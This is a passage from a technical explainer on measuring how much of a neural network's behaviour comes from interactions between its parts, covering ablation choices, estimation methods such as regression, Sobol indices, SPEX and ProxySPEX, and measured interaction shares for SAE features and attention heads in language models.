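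The choice between swapping and zeroing does not explain all of this gap. The 9th place is based on the average drop in the score, in which rises on some prompts cancel falls on others. When Guo and colleagues squared the changes before averaging them, this MLP also ranked first under zero and mean ablation. The ratio of 2.31 also needs careful interpretation, because if a part's effect on the score is linear and averages zero, the swap index is twice the zero index. This is because the difference between two independent outputs has twice the variance of one.

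The sign of δ also depends on the task. On the naming task, δ was −0.122 for the layer-0 MLP and +0.446 for the attention in layer 9. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from Alibaba, the attention in layer 0 had the biggest swap effect on factual prompts, and its δ was strongly negative.

The swap index depended heavily on the donor's content. For the layer-0 MLP, the index was 0.214 when the donor had a different subject and a different relation (such as "is a citizen of"), but 0.081 when it had the same relation. For the attention in layer 9, a donor with the same subject lowered the index from 0.067 to 0.014. How closely the donor matched in score and logit contributions mattered less. The MLP's index stayed between 0.124 and 0.189, with no clear trend, as Guo and colleagues loosened the match from the nearest prompt to a random one.

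They also found that holding the late layers' outputs at their original values undid 82% of the squared change from swapping the layer-0 MLP, so most of the effect passes through those layers.

To test the rankings, they kept only the top-ranked parts and zeroed the rest at the last token. Keeping the top two parts by swap index preserved 78.5% of the average logit difference, while keeping the top two by zero ablation preserved 26.4%. But keeping the top four by swap index preserved only 50.2%. Either the two extra parts lower the score on their own or they lower it by interacting with the others, and a ranking of single parts can't be used to tell which.

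Because one prompt produces all the activations, the inputs to IGSD are dependent. Guo and colleagues therefore bound the distance between the swap index and an ideal total index, in which each part's activation is drawn independently from its usual distribution:

|S_swap − S_ideal| ≤ (16Bε_int + 3ε_dep) / v₀

Here B bounds the size of the score, and v₀ is a lower bound on its variance in the ideal setting. ε_int measures how far a real swap is from cleanly redrawing one part, and ε_dep measures how much the variances change because the activations are dependent. Good matching can reduce ε_int but does not change ε_dep. The bound held in all 16 simulated settings that met its assumptions, but it is loose. With scores up to 10 and an ideal variance of 4, an ε_int of 0.0025 allows an error of 0.1.

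A simpler check is whether any estimated total index exceeds 1, since a true total index cannot. An estimate above 1 means that the intervention has pushed the network into an abnormal state or that the estimate is too noisy. In GPT-2 small, this happened for 3 of the 72 combinations of part and task, all in layer 0 and none on factual prompts. An index below 1 does not show that an intervention is sound.

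### How often to keep each part

The retention probability p has an effect that we can calculate exactly for two parts. Let the score be m₁m₂, an AND. It is 1 with probability p², so its variance is p²(1 − p²). The interaction Δ is 1, so by the formula of Ma and colleagues the pair's term has variance p²(1 − p)². Dividing gives

share for AND = p²(1 − p)² / [p²(1 − p)(1 + p)] = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Since swapping on and off turns an OR into one minus an AND, replacing p with 1 − p gives

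share for OR = p/(2 − p)

For XOR, the same method gives 2p(1 − p)/[1 − 2p(1 − p)].

| Retention probability | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 14% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 82% | 22% |

At p = 0.9, nearly all masks ablate at most one part. Ablating one part changes the score of an AND, so single effects account for nearly all its variance, but the score of an OR changes only when both parts are ablated. At p = 0.1, single effects account for nearly all the variance of the OR, and the score of the AND changes only when both parts are kept.

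In a larger network, the share approaches 0 as p approaches 1 if at least one part has a non-zero leave-one-out drop. This is because the variance from single effects shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, while the variance from interactions shrinks at least as fast as (1 − p)². A share measured with only a few parts off at a time can therefore be tiny even if the network has strong interactions. If every leave-one-out drop is zero, the share approaches 1 instead.

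Researchers keep very different fractions of the parts. Ma and colleagues mostly keep half of the features. Kim and colleagues keep only a quarter of the heads, because many heads contribute to the score in the models they study. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, they found that in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score. Ablating more than half of the heads at a time gave better rankings, in that fewer top-ranked heads were needed to restore most of the score.

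The OR column of the table suggests why. With a retention probability of 0.25, the backup for a redundant part is often switched off, so the part's own effect becomes visible. Kim and colleagues' additive models explained more than 77% of the variance on average in each of ten networks, but the heads may not look equally additive with 90% of them on.

The best value of p depends on the purpose. A high p keeps the network close to normal use, while a low p suits a search for a few parts that suffice for a behaviour. Measuring at several values can also separate cases that look the same at one. The AND and the OR have the same share at p = ½, but the OR's share rises with p and the AND's falls. Some comparisons hold at more than one value. Ma and colleagues found that adding pairwise terms still improved their predictions in all nine combinations tested at p = 0.75.

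### Which number to read from the output

Suppose two parts each add 3 to a logit that starts at 0, and the probability of the answer is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), as it is when there are two possible answers.

| Parts on | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both | 6 | 0.998 |

If the score is measured in logits, the effects of the two parts add exactly, so the interaction share is 0. If it is measured in probabilities, either part alone adds about 0.45, but both together add 0.50. For two interchangeable parts at p = ½, the share is I²/(I² + 2D²), where I is the interaction and D is the score with both parts on minus the score with both off. With I = −0.408 and D = 0.498, the share is about 25%. If the score is the logarithm of the probability, the share is about 27%.

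The result also depends on where the logit starts. If it starts at −3, the probabilities are 0.047, 0.5 and 0.953, which are evenly spaced, so the share in probabilities is 0. If it starts at −6, the share is 25% again, but the interaction is now synergy instead of redundancy, even though the parts do exactly the same thing in all three cases.

A right-or-wrong score can create interactions from additive logits too. Starting from the original 0, if the answer counts as correct when the logit exceeds 1, either part alone is enough and the score is an OR. If the threshold is 4, both parts are needed and the score is an AND. In both cases the interaction share at p = ½ is 1/3.

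Logits are better for studying how parts combine inside the network because they leave out the last non-linear step. Probabilities and correctness are closer to what a user experiences. The redundancy in the table is real for a user, because losing either part alone barely affects the answer.

Multiplying the score by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the share. Kim and colleagues rescale their score to 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head on, which doesn't affect the share for a single prompt. But they first subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, which can change the share because that average varies from mask to mask. Using the difference between two logits instead of one logit can also change the share. Ma and colleagues use a single logit for factual prompts but a difference for copying and verb agreement, so some of the gap they found, with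 higher shares for factual prompts, could come from the score.

### Averaging over prompts

Suppose the score is an AND of two parts on half of the prompts and an OR on the other half. At p = ½, the share is 1/3 on every prompt. But if we average the scores over prompts before decomposing them, we get

½m₁m₂ + ½(m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂) = ½m₁ + ½m₂

This is additive, so its share is 0. The interactions have opposite signs and cancel.

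Averaging the score over prompts before computing the interaction share can also inflate the share. Suppose the switches u₁ and u₂ are +1 when on and −1 when off, and the score is u₁ + ½u₁u₂ on half of the prompts and −u₁ + ½u₁u₂ on the rest. The interaction share is 1/5 on every prompt. In the average score, the single effects cancel and only the interaction remains, so the share is 1.

Decomposing each prompt separately avoids both problems, but it produces one share per prompt, which the experimenter then has to summarise. Ma and colleagues mostly report the median, which is insensitive to a minority of prompts with strong interactions. The experimenter could instead divide the sum of the prompts' interaction variances by the sum of their total variances, which gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary most. Fitting one additive model to all prompts at once measures a different quantity,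 because it also counts as unexplained any contribution that differs from prompt to prompt.

Averaging first makes sense when the average is what matters. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B and used its accuracy over 1,400 exam questions as the score. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained. Within single subjects, the figure ranged from 22% for engineering to 92% for chemistry. Their prompt-level medians for logit scores at a fixed layer were all below 9%. We cannot attribute the difference to averaging alone, because the intervention and the score also changed.

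### When the inputs depend on one another

Some common ways of drawing masks make the switches dependent. Shah and colleagues ablate a fixed fraction of the parts each time, for simplicity. With 144 heads, the correlation between any two switches is then only −1/143, but it can still matter. A score that depends only on how many heads are on is the same for every mask drawn this way, but it can vary a great deal when each switch is set independently. The weighting used to fit Shapley values also correlates the switches, because it gives more weight to masks with nearly everything on or nearly everything off. Ma and colleagues point out that the residuals then no longer measure the share of variance due to interactions.

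Natural activations are a harder case because one prompt determines all of them and earlier parts feed later ones. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the score is simply x₁. Knowing either input fixes the score, so both first-order indices are 1, even though the score doesn't use x₂. One minus their sum is −1, which cannot be an interaction share. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) explains that an ordinary index for one input also includes the effects of other inputs that are statistically dependent on it.

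One remedy in that paper is to put dependent inputs into groups that are independent of each other and compute an index for each group. This helps little with a transformer's natural activations, because they all depend on the same prompt and would end up in one group. The interaction share is always 0 when there is only one input.

*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) instead relaxes the requirement that all terms be uncorrelated. Two terms must be uncorrelated only if one involves all the inputs of the other, plus more. The term for x₁ is uncorrelated with the term for the pair x₁ and x₂, but may be correlated with the term for x₂. Counting covariances as well as variances gives indices that add up to 1. But a covariance can be negative, so an index is not always a fraction of variance.

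*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) splits a network's predictions into one function for each input feature and a remainder for interactions. The method varies the network's inputs rather than its parts, and uses oblique projections to isolate what one feature contributes by removing everything that the other features could account for. This limits double counting when the features' representations overlap, and it matches the ordinary decomposition when the representations are orthogonal. Otherwise, the terms can be correlated, so their variances may not add up to the total.

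Independent masks give a clean decomposition of variance, but they put the network in combinations of states that it may never reach by itself. Natural activations avoid those combinations, but then no single decomposition has all the properties of the one that independent masks give. Independent masks, used with an ablation that limits spoofing, are the practical choice for measuring an interaction share.

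### What a reported share must state

Two interaction shares are comparable only if the reports of both state:

- the parts, how many there are, at which token positions the experimenter switched them, and what happened to the rest of the network
- the replacement for an ablated part, including the prompts behind any average, the rule for choosing donors, and whether donors changed from run to run
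- the retention probability, and whether each switch was independent or every mask ablated a fixed number of parts
- the exact score, including any subtraction or rescaling that depends on the mask
- the prompts, whether the experimenter averaged before or after decomposing, and whether the summary is a mean, a median or a pooled ratio
- the total variance of the score, along with its value with every part on and with every part off, since the share alone does not reveal how much the behaviour changed
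- the number of masks, and whether the unexplained variance comes from masks that the additive model was not fitted to

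## Estimating the share from a limited number of runs

Computing the interaction share exactly takes one run for each of the 2ⁿ masks. That is slow for 16 parts (65,536 runs) and impossible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Measuring only the interactions between two or three heads individually is not much better, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and each average interaction takes many runs to measure.

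The share is much easier to estimate than the interactions behind it. It depends only on the variance of the score and the error of the best additive model, and we can estimate both from a random sample of masks. For 144 heads, an additive model has 145 coefficients, while a model that also includes every pair has 10,441.

### Fitting an additive model to random masks

Ma and colleagues estimate the share for 16 SAE features at a time:

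1. Draw 384 masks, keeping each feature with probability ½, and record the score for each mask.
2. Set 128 masks aside and fit an additive model to the other 256 by least squares, which means choosing the 17 coefficients that give the smallest total squared error.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the scores of the 128 held-out masks, and average the squared errors.
4. Divide this average by the variance of the held-out scores.

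The result is an estimate of SAR₁, the interaction share. SAR₂ is estimated by repeating steps 2 to 4 with a model that also has a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs, making 137 coefficients in total.

The held-out masks are essential because a model with as many coefficients as masks can usually fit every score exactly, whatever the network does. Its error on the masks used to fit it therefore doesn't measure interactions.

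Held-out error has a bias of its own. If a* is the best additive model and â is the fitted one, then

E[(g − â)²] = E[(g − a*)²] + E[(a* − â)²]

The expectations are over new random masks. The first term on the right is the structural residual, and dividing it by the variance gives the interaction share. The second is the fitting error, which arises because a limited sample gives slightly wrong coefficients. There is no cross term because a* − â is additive and so uncorrelated with the error of the best additive model. The fitting error can't be negative, so a held-out estimate overstates the share on average.

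### A worked estimate with an error bar

The earlier score g = m₁ + m₂m₃ has an exact share of 1/7, or 14.3%, at p = ½. Suppose we don't know this and estimate the share from 64 random masks, using 32 for fitting.

By chance, parts 2 and 3 are both on in 6 of the fitting masks and both off in another 6. Part 2 is on without part 3 in 10, and part 3 is on without part 2 in 10. Part 1 is on in half of each group. Least squares then gives

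−0.3125 + m₁ + 0.5m₂ + 0.5m₃

The best additive model has a constant of −0.25, so the fitted model's predictions are too low by 0.0625 on every mask. Here are its predictions for the 32 held-out masks:

| Parts on | Number of masks | Score | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.6875 | 0.0977 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.6875 | 0.0977 |
| 1 and one of the others | 8 | 1 | 1.1875 | 0.0352 |
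| 2 alone or 3 alone | 6 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0352 |
| 1 alone | 4 | 1 | 0.6875 | 0.0977 |
| None | 5 | 0 | −0.3125 | 0.0977 |

The mean squared error is 0.0703. The scores have a mean of 0.8125 and a variance of 0.4648, so the estimated share is 0.0703/0.4648, or 15.1%.

The error bar has to account for noise in both the error and the variance. For each held-out mask, we take the squared error and subtract 0.151 times the squared distance of the score from its mean. These 32 differences average to zero and have a standard deviation of 0.0735. Dividing that standard deviation by √32 and then by the variance, 0.4648, gives a standard error of 0.028. A 95% interval is therefore about 15.1% ± 5.5 percentage points, or 10% to 21%.

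This interval treats the fitted model as fixed, so it accounts for chance in the choice of held-out masks but not in the choice of fitting masks. With unlimited held-out masks, the estimate would converge to (0.0625 + 0.0039)/0.4375, or 15.2%. The 0.0039 is the squared error in the constant, which only more fitting masks can remove.

### How many masks the fit needs

If the variation that a model leaves out behaves like random noise, then by a standard least-squares result, the bias from fitting q coefficients to M masks multiplies the residual by about (M − 1)/(M − q − 1). For an additive model with 17 coefficients and 256 masks, the factor is 1.07, so a true share of 5% would appear as about 5.4%. For the pairwise model with 137 coefficients, the factor is 2.16.

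Ma and colleagues varied the number of fitting masks while keeping the held-out masks the same, and their second-order residuals follow this rule closely:

| Fitting masks | Held-out second-order residual | Expected inflation | Residual after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 7.2 | 0.0042 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 3.5 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 2.6 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 2.2 | 0.0042 |

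The held-out residual still changed by about 21% between 224 and 256 masks, and Ma and colleagues warn against treating it as precise. The corrected values barely changed, which suggests the true residual was near 0.004, less than half the estimate from 256 masks. Pairs therefore probably explain more of the interaction share than they appear to in the uncorrected figures.

Comparing the two models took less data than estimating the size of the residual. Adding pairs improved the predicted ranking of masks in only 9 of 18 combinations of model and behaviour with 160 fitting masks, but in all 18 with 224 or more.

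By the same rule, an additive model of 144 heads needs about 3,050 fitting masks to keep the inflation below 5%, while a model that also includes every pair needs about 219,000. This is why an experimenter can often estimate how much of the variance comes from interactions without being able to tell which ones are responsible.

### Comparing pairs of masks

Sensitivity analysts more often estimate the indices directly, without fitting a model. The R package *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021) includes several formulas for this, all of which compare runs that share some inputs and differ in others.

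For network parts, the procedure starts with two independent lists of N random masks, A and B. For each part i, we then make a third list, Aᵢ, by copying A and replacing the setting of switch i in each mask with its setting in the corresponding mask of B. With V as the variance of the score, the default formulas in *sensobol* are

Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ g(B)[g(Aᵢ) − g(A)] / V

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [g(A) − g(Aᵢ)]² / V

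Sᵢ is the first-order index of part i, and Tᵢ is its total index. The formula for Sᵢ comes from a 2010 paper by Saltelli and others, and the one for Tᵢ from a 1999 paper by Jansen.

The formula for Sᵢ works because a mask in B and its counterpart in Aᵢ share only switch i, so the average product of their scores is Vᵢ plus the squared mean score. A mask in B shares nothing with its counterpart in A, so the average product of those scores is the squared mean, and subtracting it leaves Vᵢ. For Tᵢ, redrawing switch i while keeping the others fixed gives the total index, as explained earlier.

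Jansen also gave a formula for the first-order index that uses squared differences:

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − (1/2N) Σ [g(B) − g(Aᵢ)]² / V

Running A, B and the n mixed lists takes N(n + 2) runs, or 146,000 for 144 heads and N = 1,000. With on/off switches and p = ½, a switch has the same setting in A and B about half of the time. When switch i does, the mask in Aᵢ is identical to the one in A and needs no new run, which reduces the total to about 74,000.

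The interaction share is one minus the sum of the n first-order indices, so an estimate of it combines the errors in all n estimates. Puy and colleagues used a test function with eight inputs whose exact interaction share, calculated from its formula, is 7.4%. With 10,240 runs, the estimated first-order indices added up to 0.942, giving a share of 5.8%. But the largest index alone had a standard error of 0.069, which is larger than the estimated share.

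The estimates of the total indices were more precise. The standard error for the same input was 0.036, and for the next most important input it was 0.013, compared with 0.039 for the first-order index. The total indices added up to 1.088. Their sum is the mean dimension, so subtracting 1 gives an estimated upper bound of 8.8% on the interaction share. If that bound is low enough for the purpose, the first-order indices don't need to be estimated.

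Puy and colleagues obtained these standard errors with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on rows drawn from the original sample with replacement. Each draw has to keep related scores together. Guo and colleagues, for example, computed error bars for their swap and zero indices by resampling the prompts 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's original, swapped and zeroed scores as a set.

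Regression usually needs fewer runs to estimate the share alone, because every run helps to estimate every coefficient. The paired method uses most of its runs to study one part at a time. Those runs are worthwhile if the experimenter wants total indices, which show whether each part is involved in interactions without requiring a list of the interactions.

### SPEX: searching for a few large interactions

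We need an assumption about the network to find out which interactions matter without testing every set of parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the Walsh–Fourier coefficients are sparse (nearly all are close to zero) and that the large ones belong to small sets. The method was developed for words, sentences and image patches, but it works for any parts that can be switched on and off.

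When there are few parts, the recommended method is the LASSO, which is simpler. It fits a regression over all interactions up to a chosen order, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients that pushes most of them to zero. But 144 heads form 481 million sets of five, too many to include in a regression.

SPEX avoids the list by choosing masks that group coefficients into sums. For example, if two switches always have the same setting, their single effects can't be separated, and the runs give only the sum of the two coefficients. SPEX starts with eight on/off values, which have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, each giving one mask. For each part, it picks a random subset of these values and sets the part's switch according to whether an odd or even number of them are on. Running all 256 masks sorts the 2ⁿ coefficients into 256 groups and gives the sum of each group. If the coefficients are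 sparse, many groups contain only one large coefficient, so the sum is close to that coefficient's value.

Next, we identify the set of parts that this coefficient belongs to. If we flip the same switches in all 256 masks and run the network again, the coefficient changes sign when the flips include an odd number of the parts in its set, and otherwise stays the same. Flipping one part at a time would reveal the set, but it would take n rounds. SPEX instead flips combinations of switches chosen from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, and needs only about t·log₂ n rounds to identify any set of up to t parts.

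The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which occur when the smaller coefficients in a group add up to a substantial total. Decoding works if the number of wrong signs plus the number of parts in the set is at most t. With t = 5, the setting that Kang and colleagues use, the code tolerates up to three wrong signs for a pair and none for a set of five.

SPEX repeats the procedure with three different groupings. Once it has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every group containing it. This can leave one of those groups with only one large coefficient, which SPEX can then identify, and the search continues until nothing more can be decoded. The procedure takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs in total, or about 27,500 for 144 heads. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can be done in parallel.

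Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse, and even a simple rule can produce such coefficients. If a score is 1 only when ten particular parts are all on, it has 1,023 Walsh–Fourier coefficients of equal size. Of these, 386 belong to sets of more than five parts, and a code with t = 5 is not guaranteed to identify them. The same rule has only one non-zero Möbius term when terms are measured with all other parts off. Kang and colleagues still chose the Walsh–Fourier form because it keeps small errors in the scores small, whereas an earlier algorithm based on Möbius terms amplified them and failed in practice.

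### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needed about a tenth as many as SPEX to predict masked outputs equally well when the switches controlled parts of the input. It first trains a cheap substitute, or proxy, for the network:

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and run the network on each.
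2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. Each tree is a series of yes/no questions about which parts are on, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Walsh–Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two tests on inputs.
4. If it improves predictions in cross-validation, fit the values of those coefficients again by regression on the original masks.

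Step 3 requires no further runs of the network, because the coefficients can be calculated exactly from the structure of each tree. At a question about part i, the coefficient of any set without i is the average of that set's coefficients in the two branches. The coefficient of the same set with i added is half the difference between them, subtracting the "off" branch from the "on" branch.

A tree for the AND of A and B can split first on A. If A is off, the tree predicts 0. If A is on, it splits on B and predicts 1 when B is on and 0 when B is off. The branch with A on has a constant of ½ and a coefficient of ½ for B, while the other branch has only zeros. Averaging the two branches gives ¼ for the constant and for B, and taking half their difference gives ¼ for A and for the pair. The three non-constant terms therefore have equal variance, so the interaction share is 1/3, which is the correct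 value for AND.

A tree of depth d can have on the order of 4ᵈ coefficients, so step 3 discards most of them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a faster alternative that computes the chosen interaction index directly from the trees.

Butler and colleagues used 5,000 masks for the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor. A regression with every pair of those heads would have 4,657 coefficients, and by the rule above, fitting it to 5,000 masks would inflate the residual almost fifteenfold.

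ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it relies on hierarchy: when a set of parts has a large interaction, smaller sets of those parts tend to have large effects too. To measure this tendency, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients, removed one member at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. This was true more than 80% of the time in both a film-review sentiment task and an image-caption task.

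This is encouraging, but the evidence is about words and image patches rather than heads or neurons. It also comes from functions that SPEX recovered, so it can't include interactions that SPEX missed.

XOR has no such hierarchy. The algorithm that builds a tree usually chooses each split by how much it immediately reduces the prediction error. In an XOR of A and B at p = ½, A has no average effect, so splitting on A first doesn't help. Splitting on B next would solve the problem, but the algorithm would choose A over dozens of irrelevant parts only by chance. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when the trees performed poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-part interactions and no smaller effects.

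A missed interaction also distorts the share if we calculate it from the proxy alone. Suppose half of a network's variance comes from one part acting alone and half from an XOR of two others, and the proxy's trees learn only the single effect. The proxy then has an interaction share of 0, while the network's share is 50%. Testing the proxy on held-out masks reveals the problem, because the proxy leaves half of the variance unexplained. An additive regression would give about 50% without identifying the XOR, since its residual includes every interaction. It is therefore safer to estimate the share by regression and use SPEX or ProxySPEX to identify the interactions that contribute to it.

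### Checks and warning signs

A useful control is to run the estimator on a score that must be additive, so that the true interaction share is 0. Ma and colleagues did this by replacing the network's output with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation they were modifying. In 11 controls, the largest median estimate was about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. A clearly positive estimate would indicate a mistake in the masks, the ablation or the fitting code.

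Passing this test doesn't show that enough masks were used for the fit. If a score is exactly additive, there is no structural residual to inflate, and as few as 17 suitable masks can recover all 17 coefficients exactly. A second control therefore needs interactions of known size. Ma and colleagues also tested artificial functions with true shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, and recovered all three to within rounding. The estimators for paired samples need the same kind of test. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) compares indices calculated from a polynomial's formula with estimates from 30,000 runs.

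Estimates should also be stable when the masks change. When Ma and colleagues split the same 384 masks differently, their first-order residuals typically changed by only 2.3%. But when they drew five new sets of 384 masks for individual prompts, the estimates typically varied by 13.7% of their average. New splits reuse the same runs, so they can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Averaging over many prompts reduces this random variation but does not remove the bias from fitting error, which raises each prompt's estimate on average.

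A negative pairwise share is a clear sign of a poor fit, because adding pairs cannot make the best possible model worse. When Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B with 16 features, they got negative values in 5 of the 14 exam subjects. In law, the estimated residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93 when they added pairs. The 512 fitting masks were too few to estimate pairwise interactions reliably in those subjects, so the interactions may still be present.

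The share can be most misleading when the score hardly varies. It is a ratio, so a small error in a tiny variance can change it greatly. Ma and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to the estimated variance to avoid dividing by zero, and define the residual as 0 if the variance is 0, so a score that never changes in the sample looks perfectly additive.

The earlier example of ten redundant parts can produce this result. Its true share is about 0.99, but only one of the 1,024 masks, the one that turns every part off, makes the score drop. A random sample of 384 masks has a 69% chance of missing that mask, in which case the estimated share is 0. One extra run with every part off would reveal the drop.

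## What has been measured inside networks

Researchers have tested how well separate effects add up for sparse-autoencoder features, attention heads, convolutional filters and rows of weight matrices. Ma and colleagues estimated the interaction share directly. Most of the other studies measured related quantities, such as the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which give an upper bound on the share or a rough idea of its size.

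### SAE features at one layer

Ma and colleagues estimated the share in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, using seven language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The median share over prompts was above zero in all 57 combinations. This is expected for non-linear networks, so the size of the share is more informative than whether it is above zero.

Their broadest comparison covers six behaviours in three models, at one fairly late layer of each, with 1,000 prompts per behaviour. For each prompt, they applied the procedure described earlier to the 16 most active features at one token position. These are the median shares:

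| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun in a biography | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| The naming task | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

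On a typical prompt, an additive model of these 16 features explains more than 90% of the variance. That is a good fit, but the errors are larger than they may appear from the percentages, because variance is measured in squared units. If 4% of the variance is unexplained, the typical error is √0.04, or 20%, of the score's standard deviation. On the naming task in Gemma, the additive model wrongly predicted whether a mask would raise or lower the intact network's score for 12.8% of the held-out masks.

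Recalling a fact had a higher share than copying or verb agreement in all three models, but the ranking of the other behaviours varied between models. Comparing numbers, for example, had the lowest share of the six in Gemma but the third highest in Llama, so a behaviour's share in one model is a poor predictor of its share in another.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts. For the naming task in Gemma, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9% to 4.5%, but the first 100 prompts in the dataset's fixed order had a median of 2.1%, half that of the full 1,000. For pronouns in Llama, the first 100 gave 10.9% instead of 8.2%. The interval accounts for chance in drawing prompts from the same mixture, but not for a change in the mixture.

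Pairwise terms accounted for 63% to 87% of the estimated interaction share in every model for verb agreement, pronouns, facts and the naming task. They accounted for only 28% for number comparison in Gemma.

### From early layers to late ones

Ma and colleagues also repeated the measurement at several depths. The table gives the median share at the earliest and latest layers they sampled for three behaviours:

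| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layers 9 and 29 | Mistral-7B, layers 8 and 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layers 8 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 11.2% → 1.2% | 17.7% → 2.0% | 20.0% → 25.6% |
| Recalling a fact | 17.2% → 7.6% | 26.6% → 5.5% | 28.2% → 9.2% |
| The naming task | 22.5% → 7.3% | 12.7% → 1.5% | 21.5% → 17.7% |

The share fell in eight of the nine comparisons. Fewer non-linear steps remain between a late layer and the output, so the effects of its features have fewer opportunities to combine. Late features might also combine more simply by nature. To separate the two explanations, Ma and colleagues ran the same test on rotated directions that span the same space as the features. The share for those directions also fell in eight of nine comparisons, so the smaller number of remaining steps explains at least part of the trend.

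The share does not fall steadily with depth. When Llama compared numbers, it was 32% at layer 8, 13% at layer 16, 6% at layer 21 and 21% at layer 27. In Gemma, it was 20%, 14%, 2% and 6% at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The six-behaviour comparison used layer 21 in Llama and layer 22 in Gemma, where these shares were lowest. For copying in Llama, the share was 4.5% at layer 21 but 25.6% at layer 27. The first table's shares for interactions between SAE features are all below 9%, but the same models and behaviours reach 32% at other layers.

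Interactions at early layers also involve larger sets of features. For the naming task in Mistral, pairs accounted for 34% of the estimated interaction share at layer 8 and 76% at layer 24, and this proportion rose in all nine comparisons. Correcting for fitting error, as before, raises Mistral's percentages to about 67% and 88%, but about a third of the interaction at layer 8 still involves three or more features.

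### Steering with several features at once

Experimenters can also use SAE features to steer a network, which means adding a feature's direction to the network's activations to change its behaviour. For the steering experiment mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues took 16 directions that other researchers had published for improving exam performance in Llama-3.1 8B. Each direction belongs to a different layer between 12 and 30 and has a fixed published strength. In this experiment the mask specifies which directions to add, so turning every switch off leaves the network unchanged.

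The score was accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. The experiment covered 1,024 combinations of directions and used half of them for fitting.

| Model fitted | Variance left unexplained | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Additive plus all pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Rank fidelity is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the held-out combinations. It averaged 0.98 for additive models of removed features, so 0.59 is a large drop. Someone who tested each direction separately and added the results would often choose the wrong combination.

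Correcting for fitting error brings the two residuals down to about 0.62 and 0.28, so pairs explain more than half of the interaction. The estimates are still rough. A smaller run with 384 combinations of 16 directions gave a residual of 0.78 for the additive model instead of 0.64, and fitting error is too small to explain that gap.

Steering may differ from removing active features partly because of where the changes enter the network. In the removal experiments, all 16 contributions enter at one point and sum before any later layer processes them. In the steering experiment, a direction added at layer 12 changes what layers 13 to 30 compute, and every later direction is added to an activation that the earlier ones have already altered.

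Steering also moves the network away from its normal state in a different way from removing features that the prompt activated. It adds directions that the prompt may not have activated, and later layers may respond to an unusual combination of them in ways that adding each direction alone does not reveal.

The scores also differ. The removal experiments used logits on single prompts, while the steering experiment used accuracy averaged over many questions. As explained earlier, a right-or-wrong threshold and averaging can each raise the share. Ma and colleagues did not test these factors separately.

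### Attention heads in groups of layers

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX, their tree-based search for interactions, on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups of 96 heads. Each mask turned off a random selection of the heads in one group, half of them on average, and left the rest of the network on. The score was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

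Interactions made up a markedly larger fraction of the variance in the deeper groups, especially those between heads in the same layer. Butler and colleagues show this in a chart but do not give the percentages in the text. The fractions describe the fitted trees, so they leave out any variance the trees failed to capture.

This trend is the opposite of the one for SAE features, whose share usually fell with depth. The two results are compatible because the experiments used different parts, ablation methods and scores. The use of accuracy as the score may be the main reason for the difference. If ablating late heads changes only a few of the 120 answers, a few threshold crossings make up most of the variance, and interactions appear at threshold crossings.

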